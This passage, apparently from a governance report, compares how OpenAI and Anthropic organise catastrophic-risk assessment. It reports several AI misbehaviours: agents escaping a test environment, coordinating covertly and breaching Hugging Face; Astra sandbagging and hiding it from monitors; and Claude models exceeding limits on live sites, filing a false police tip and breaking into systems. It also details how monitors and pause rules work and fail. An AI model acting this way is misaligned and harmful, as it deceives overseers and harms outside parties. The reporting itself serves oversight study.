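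The criticism about accountability is stronger, but TNW overstates it when it writes that a named team "owned" the decision on whether a model had reached a critical threshold. Under version 2, that decision belonged to the SAG. Preparedness, which had no permanent head for many months, only supplied the evidence. The old structure was not especially transparent inside the company. One former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety work was divided into silos and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised." Dividing the work further could make this problem worse, but it already existed when OpenAI had a dedicated team.

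Brockman's argument is most convincing for problems that engineers can fix during development. It is less convincing when an assessor has to tell colleagues that months of shared work should not be released. Working closely with them makes the assessor better informed, but it also makes that conversation more awkward. OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the critical threshold, so the company could still act on a serious warning after the reorganisation. When TNW reported this, however, OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the new subject leaders were responsible.

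### Departures in 2026

Several other safety leaders left OpenAI or changed jobs in the same year. The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July, a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

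These departures were part of a wider turnover. TNW cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left that year, including people who ran sales and operations. One source told Axios that the exits were a "long-overdue" removal of underperforming leaders, while Axios attributed the recent changes mainly to strategy. Neither explanation shows why any particular safety leader left.

The exits of Heidecke and Agarwal probably mattered most for the assessment of catastrophic risk. Heidecke had overseen the evaluations, and Agarwal had led the group that judged them. Both left in the month when OpenAI was changing who did this work, so fewer people remained who knew why earlier decisions were made. Jain's promotion limited the damage because she already knew the safety teams. But according to Axios, Wired was still describing in August the reorganisation of the teams that oversee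 alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models as messy.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day. It said in a statement that its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also said it had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

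The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied this in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that OpenAI's messages about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal there until the week before. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, lists the letter's addressees as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The researchers also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

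OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that OpenAI also sent a memo to its staff. Forlini linked the three to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This link helps to explain why the case drew so much attention, but it does not show that OpenAI dismissed them for their part in the investigation.

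OpenAI has a legitimate interest in strict rules on disclosure. Safety researchers may know how to get round a model's safeguards, or which of its abilities would be most useful to an attacker, and a company cannot let each researcher decide which outsiders may learn this. An unauthorised disclosure is not safe just because the recipient means well. But outside specialists can find errors that insiders miss, and researchers can hardly work with them without discussing findings. If OpenAI had tolerated some informal sharing and then dismissed people for it without warning, other researchers would sensibly stop talking to outsiders even where the rules still allowed it.

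The public evidence does not establish which description is accurate. OpenAI investigated its own accusation, and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. Both sides could be partly right, because a dismissal for a real breach can still frighten people who have done nothing wrong. The SAG, which received the letter, was poorly placed to examine the complaint if leadership still appointed its members, as it did under version 2. The board's committee, which also received the letter, was more independent of management.

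Any such fear could do more harm now that OpenAI has divided the subjects among different leaders. In a team that works on every subject, a biologist is likely to hear about a worrying cyber result during ordinary work. When biology and cyber staff report through different leaders, someone has to decide to pass the result on.

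## How OpenAI's arrangement handled the Hugging Face incident and the Astra model

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. In July, models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company slowed Astra's development and released the model in September. OpenAI still had its dedicated Preparedness team during the first event, but had reportedly divided that team's work among senior staff before the second.

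OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's chronology of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June, which OpenAI disclosed in a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face and Astra | OpenAI's safety organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Dylan Scandinaro heads Preparedness, and Johannes Heidecke heads Safety Systems |
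| 27 June | On-call staff look into an alert and let the evaluation continue | No reported change |
| 5–8 July | The security team repairs the affected system, and evaluations restart | Early July: OpenAI puts its safety teams under a research executive |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers | 10 July: Wired reports the merger and Heidecke's departure |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, starts stopping the runs and discloses its role | No reported change |
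| End of July | OpenAI investigates the attack | OpenAI reportedly divides Preparedness by subject |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Saachi Jain leads Safety Systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause, a hold on its largest run and a rewriting of its framework | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run | No reported change |
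| 1–3 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, then releases it | No reported change |

The reported division of the team came after the attack and so cannot have caused it. The merger of safety and research is harder to rule out as a cause because it happened at about the same time, but by then staff had already missed the warnings of May and June. The change of managers might have distracted people while they could still have stopped the attack, though there is no evidence that it did.

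### Why the monitors were off

The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. As is usual in capability testing, they had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, so the danger arose during the testing meant to reveal it. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

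OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its large training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that monitoring was off because the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Constantin calls him the person responsible for predicting what the models will do, but that does not show that he chose which evaluations to monitor.

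His explanation is also incomplete. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates "High" for cyber risk, also took part and copied some private data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely internal deployments and major training runs. OpenAI had therefore underestimated the risk from a kind of work as well as from a model.

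OpenAI has not said publicly who made either judgement. It may have been the researchers who ran the evaluations, the security staff who looked after the test environment, the safety managers, or someone else. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not settle the question, because it is mainly about deployments. It also covers a model still in development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If OpenAI underestimated a model's risk, the model could therefore be both unmonitored and outside the formal process. The SAG could rule on doubtful cases, but only if somebody referred them to it.

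### The missed warnings

In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the test machines could reach. The team also saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' message board in Artifactory. According to Axios, the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

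By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system. Evaluations then resumed. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day the rebuilt system was ready.

OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July response, whom it does not name. These leaders treated the problem as a security fault and repaired it competently. An alignment researcher might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were helping each other get out, but the people who had seen this in May were apparently not part of the discussion.

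The on-call staff's decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, and a fair judgement would depend on how many similar alerts had proved harmless. But the company had two earlier sightings to compare with the July crash, and nobody connected them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

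### Astra's path to release

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI initially concluded from expert assessments and a few days of tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

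Later tests strengthened the finding. In one, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser, but were not allowed to give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke a version without some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official version. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra could break into phones, browsers and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the laboratory's seven hardest challenges.

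The evidence was therefore somewhat mixed, and on 1 September OpenAI chose the stricter grade. By then the grade no longer delayed the release. *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement that gave the grade, also concluded that OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This was 27 days after the first public warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

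In between, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. The reason for the pause is not entirely clear. The 18 August announcement cites both Hugging Face and Astra, while the 1 September announcement says the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and was meant to strengthen the training systems. Forlini reports that OpenAI also told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and notes that the company had never before paused parts of development over safety concerns.

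### A slowdown instead of a halt

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development, which is a weaker requirement than halting it.

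On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met the controls and was going ahead, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. Unlike this pause, the two-week pause also covered other models intended for release, but it applied only to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has two reasonable defences. In August it found that it could not rule out Critical, whereas the instruction to halt applies to models that have reached that level. The instruction also lapses once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not finished building them, so it may not have to stop for long if it writes its new standards quickly.

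Neither defence is complete. Version 2 also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined its new security requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face attack, so at least some work on Astra probably continued while it was writing them. Version 2 lists detailed security controls only for the High level, so outsiders have no published Critical standard against which to check OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

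The published test results have a similar gap. Under version 2, OpenAI sets a level of performance that each safeguard must reach. In its 1 September announcement, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not say what level was required. The result is a clear improvement, but readers cannot tell how much residual risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

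On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of its rule more closely than its wording. It accepted real delays and tightened controls on the work that continued. But it decided for itself that a partial pause was enough, and it did not explain in its August announcements why the instruction to halt did not apply.

### Who made the decisions

OpenAI's executives explained the decisions in public, but they did not necessarily make them. Sam Altman defended the slowdown on social media, saying the company had always promised to do this if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mia Glaese, who had taken charge of the safety teams in July, presented the Critical finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

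| Decision | Who explained it in public | Who made it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Not to monitor the evaluations | Pachocki | Not named |
| To continue after the 27 June alert | OpenAI, in its technical report | On-call staff |
| That Astra might be Critical | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Not named |
| To pause training and hold the largest run | Altman and Pachocki | Not named |
| To restart the largest run | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Not named |
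| That Astra was Critical | Glaese | Not named |
| To release Astra | OpenAI, in the system card | Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG |

The SAG's role is documented only for the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, summarises an internal Safeguards Report and states that this report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches the procedure in version 2 and shows that the committee was still working after the reorganisation. The system card does not record whether the members disagreed.

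Under version 2, the SAG should also have judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold. It may well have, but OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman or a delegate presumably approved the pause, since version 2 reserves final decisions for leadership. Who approved the restart on 28 August is hardest to trace. Two days earlier, OpenAI had promised clearer rules on who could approve restarting a run.

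### How each design performed

The Hugging Face incident is evidence that a dedicated team is not enough. In May and June, OpenAI had a standing Preparedness team with a permanent head, yet a warning seen in one part of the company did not reach the people who needed it in another. This failure happened before the reorganisation, under the design its critics prefer, and is the kind they expect when no single team sees everything.

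The incident does not show that the Preparedness team did its job badly, because OpenAI has not said that the team was responsible for watching internal evaluations or that anyone told it what the agents had done. If nobody was responsible for watching them, neither dividing the team by subject nor keeping it together would have given anyone that responsibility. The more specific lesson is that OpenAI had built its assessment process mainly around releases, while the agents did their damage before any release was planned.

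OpenAI slowed Astra only about a week after the reported division of responsibilities. This is evidence against the opposite fear, that a company with divided responsibilities could no longer slow a profitable model. In the system card, OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement, and it treats a human attacker and a model acting on its own as two routes to the same cyber harm. Somebody evidently still combined the specialists' findings, which gives modest support to Brockman's case for the reorganisation.

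But any competent arrangement would have noticed a jump in capability as large as Astra's. The model earned full marks on one public hacking benchmark even at its lowest setting, although OpenAI suspects it had seen some of the answers. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, and safety experts were publicly calling for slower development after the attack. The thresholds predated the new arrangement, so its designers deserve little credit for them. A borderline result in biology, shortly before a promised launch and with no recent scandal, would be a much better test of whether the subject leaders can delay a release.

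The two events are also connected. If the Hugging Face incident prompted much of the pause, nobody can know how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of Astra alone.

### The new monitoring duties

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August it has also required it for every other internal use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying.

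For the most serious alerts, the system calls in the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff could let an evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. Making a pause the default also reduces the risk that each of the three teams will wait for the others to act.

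OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too broad, because the estimate does not cover all of OpenAI's computing. It is still a lot of computing power for a safeguard that customers never see, and the research managers who must accept it also want their experiments to finish quickly. Making monitoring mandatory means that safety staff do not have to persuade these managers again for every run.

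OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. This extends the idea of a release decision to internal use. However, OpenAI does not identify in its safety overview who decides whether a model has passed.

The pause rule only helps if the monitors detect a problem. OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra generally better behaved than its predecessor, but monitors may give responders fewer warnings as models improve. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

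### The unfinished rewriting of the framework

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. The company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had previously only imagined, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version is meant to cover training as well as deployment, and OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations. Under the existing rules, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides.

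OpenAI designated and released Astra under the old Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news section lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, though these include one on detecting misaligned models and another on a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is not the promised rewrite. When OpenAI published it, the company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

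Version 2 therefore remains OpenAI's latest known public description of who does what. It does not mention the subject leaders, and it gives nobody below the chief executive or a delegate explicit authority to stop a training run. The August emergency rules let responders pause one, but OpenAI has published only an outline of them, which does not name who approves a restart.

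## Anthropic: a responsible officer, several research teams and a board trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a catastrophic risk assessment is adequate and which development or release plans may go ahead. OpenAI's SAG, by contrast, only makes recommendations. Several Anthropic research teams supply the evidence. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, usually receive the decision after the two officials have made it.

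Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for AI that automates research, but not for cyberattacks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice anyway.

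### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the risk assessments. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks that major contracts are consistent with it, handles reports that colleagues have broken it, and makes sure the work has enough resources.

The policy is less clear about whether the officer alone can stop a release. The chief executive and the officer give final approval to every Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of its models. This seems to mean that both must agree, so the officer could block a release by refusing. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. A chief executive with that power could replace an officer who refused. Overriding the officer would be hard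 to hide, though, because Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

Founders of the company have held the post. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. At that time, Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams. Version 3.4 does not name the current officer.

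A chief science officer knows the models well and has the standing to contradict a chief executive. But the same person leads research that makes the models more capable. In the three lines model, that is a first-line job, while challenging a release belongs to the second line. A co-founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success. Anthropic's arrangement makes it unusually clear who must answer for a decision, but those people are not very independent.

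The two officials' judgement has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It commits to some measures itself and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, but does not commit to following the stricter ones alone. The chief executive and the officer, who used to decide mainly whether the company had met a requirement, must now also decide whether a model's benefits justify its remaining risk.

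### From several teams to one report

The policy does not assign any step to a named team, but Anthropic's other publications show roughly how the work is divided. The Frontier Red Team tests dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the Alignment team studies whether models act against their developers' intentions. Safeguards staff build automated filters, called classifiers, that detect and block harmful requests, and security staff protect the models from theft.

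| Step | Who does it at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Testing abilities and behaviour | Mainly the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment team |
| Building safeguards | Safeguards and security staff |
| Assessing the risks and drafting the Risk Report | "Internal subject matter experts" |
| Criticising the draft | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Approving the report and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
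| Receiving the decision | The board and the trust |
| Checking that the company followed its procedures | An outside reviewer, about once a year |

Anthropic combines the teams' findings in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the separate threats, give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not name a lead author, so the chief executive and the officer are the first identifiable people responsible for the whole judgement.

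Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the position on 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the technical blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz found other uncomfortable admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. But its specialists had made the earlier judgement about weapons without knowing that one of the main safeguards was incomplete, and a second signatory who was also unaware of the gap could not have corrected the error.

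The evidence can also be thin. By the time of the February 2026 report, Anthropic's models could already pass most of the tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew how useful the model was in their work, but they were also judging their employer's product.

The reports cover some models that Anthropic never sells. One of them, "Model 2", which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. When a new internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed, the policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis, though staff may already be using the model when the 30 days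 begin. Covering internal models avoids a weakness of OpenAI's version 2 framework, which mainly covers deployments.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 from tests to release

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November 2026. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the hardest judgement concerned automated research. A company reaches the automated research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

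Doubling the rate here means fitting two years of progress into one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make AI development nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective in a year, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first. Doubling researchers' productivity might have a much smaller effect.

Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Anthropic also concluded that the model had not met the threshold as a whole, "though this assessment is uncertain", and released it. Under the policy, the responsible officer approves such deployments. The analysis in the system card matters because Anthropic does not produce a full Risk Report for each release.

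On 10 November, the day after the card's date, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the statements in the card and the filing can both be true, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed only the safety documents could have missed the more important judgement.

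Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

A week before that date, version 3.4 had reworded the threshold to make clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. Still, the chief executive and the officer who judge whether a threshold has been crossed also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes, which provides some protection against moving a threshold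 for convenience.

Reaching the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and strengthen its security and its tests of safeguards. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that he is willing to delay releases at a cost to the company, but it does not show what would happen if the officer wanted a delay and he did not.

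### Internal criticism and outside review

Before the two officials decide, Anthropic asks employees to look for weak methods and missing evidence in the draft report. Their feedback goes to the officials, and later to the board and the trust with the final report, so critics inside the company can reach people above the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to pass on each objection word for word, so what recipients learn about the objections depends largely on who compiles the feedback. OpenAI makes no comparable promise to record dissent under version 2 of its framework.

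The company has been willing to publish criticism. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run based on its models of summer 2025, with an internal review and another by METR. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, which, according to Mowshowitz, raised the concern that training might teach models to do well on the alignment tests without making them safer. A review by Claude can help find errors, but it is hardly independent, since Claude is assessing risks that it poses itself.

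Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

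In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted breaches it had found itself: it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and decided to track compliance better. The yearly outside review is closer to an audit, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, so a careful reviewer could approve the process behind a mistaken judgement about a model.

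Outside reviewers, mostly METR, separately scrutinise the content of the judgements. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions, but the reviewers worked only from the internal report.

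METR had much more access for its next two publications, on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, despite METR's doubts about the threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is plausible, since faster competitors would also increase the risk, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot examine.

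The policy requires an outside review whenever the trust requests one, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each decide that too much is missing, so management cannot avoid a review by disagreeing. It is less clear whether the November announcement makes a review compulsory, because Anthropic based the announcement partly on future models and did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed the threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the company is already going beyond these requirements by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees.

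### The board, the trust and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep people without ordinary shareholder interests involved in governing Anthropic. It gained the power to request outside reviews in April 2026. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval when choosing reviewers and brief it regularly. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one at least next time.

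The trust and the board usually learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. However, the trust and the board must also approve a report if its case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. This rule is valuable because the argument is tempting for any company competing with others. But the policy does not specify who decides whether a case depends heavily enough on the argument, and the people who first present the case have a reason to understate how much it does.

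The trust's greater power is over the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust elects a majority of the directors, while a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Anthropic set out this arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that the founders hold the special share through a company and that the trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock.

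Public investors cannot easily force Anthropic to release a model sooner. The trust can choose directors who would support a cautious officer and could presumably overrule the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Its independence is therefore weakest when staff support the founders in a dispute, although employees who worry about safety might side with the trust. Mowshowitz also describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It can replace directors, but it depends on the company's specialists or outside reviewers to learn whether a model is dangerous.

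If the officer is still a co-founder, both people who approve a Risk Report belong to the group that holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters. That makes the officer harder to sideline than a hired manager. But the two signatories then also share commercial interests and a long working relationship, so the second signature is less of a check than the policy suggests.

### The disclosure of October 2026

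On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world effects minimal. None of the actions came near a catastrophe, but they do test whether the company notices when a model does something it should not.

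One case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

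The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Bot Mutiny calls this a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, though the gap was 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, in Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), stressed that such cases involve grieving families.

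A long delay in detecting the incident would suggest weak monitoring, while a long delay in reporting it would suggest that staff did not know who should contact the police or how quickly. The Responsible Scaling Policy would have helped with neither, because it sets no deadline for telling outsiders about an incident and gives no named official the job of watching evaluations. A false tip is far less serious than what the policy counts as catastrophic risk, but the same monitoring might one day have to catch a much more dangerous action.

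The tip was also not the only oversight. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Mowshowitz writes that it ran the search only after the events at OpenAI.

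That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found them in August while preparing files requested by METR, an outside reviewer, and that the transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the Frontier Red Team, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as severe.

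The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported, on 4 August, that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of the institute's 43 runs and had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's Alignment team later investigated these findings in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The team released its analysis together with an independent report, which gave readers an account from outside the company.

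Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, introduced by the end of August, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. It also checks for unexpected internet access. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was supposed to be on live webpages and did not need to escape. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

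## Google DeepMind: review councils inside a large product company

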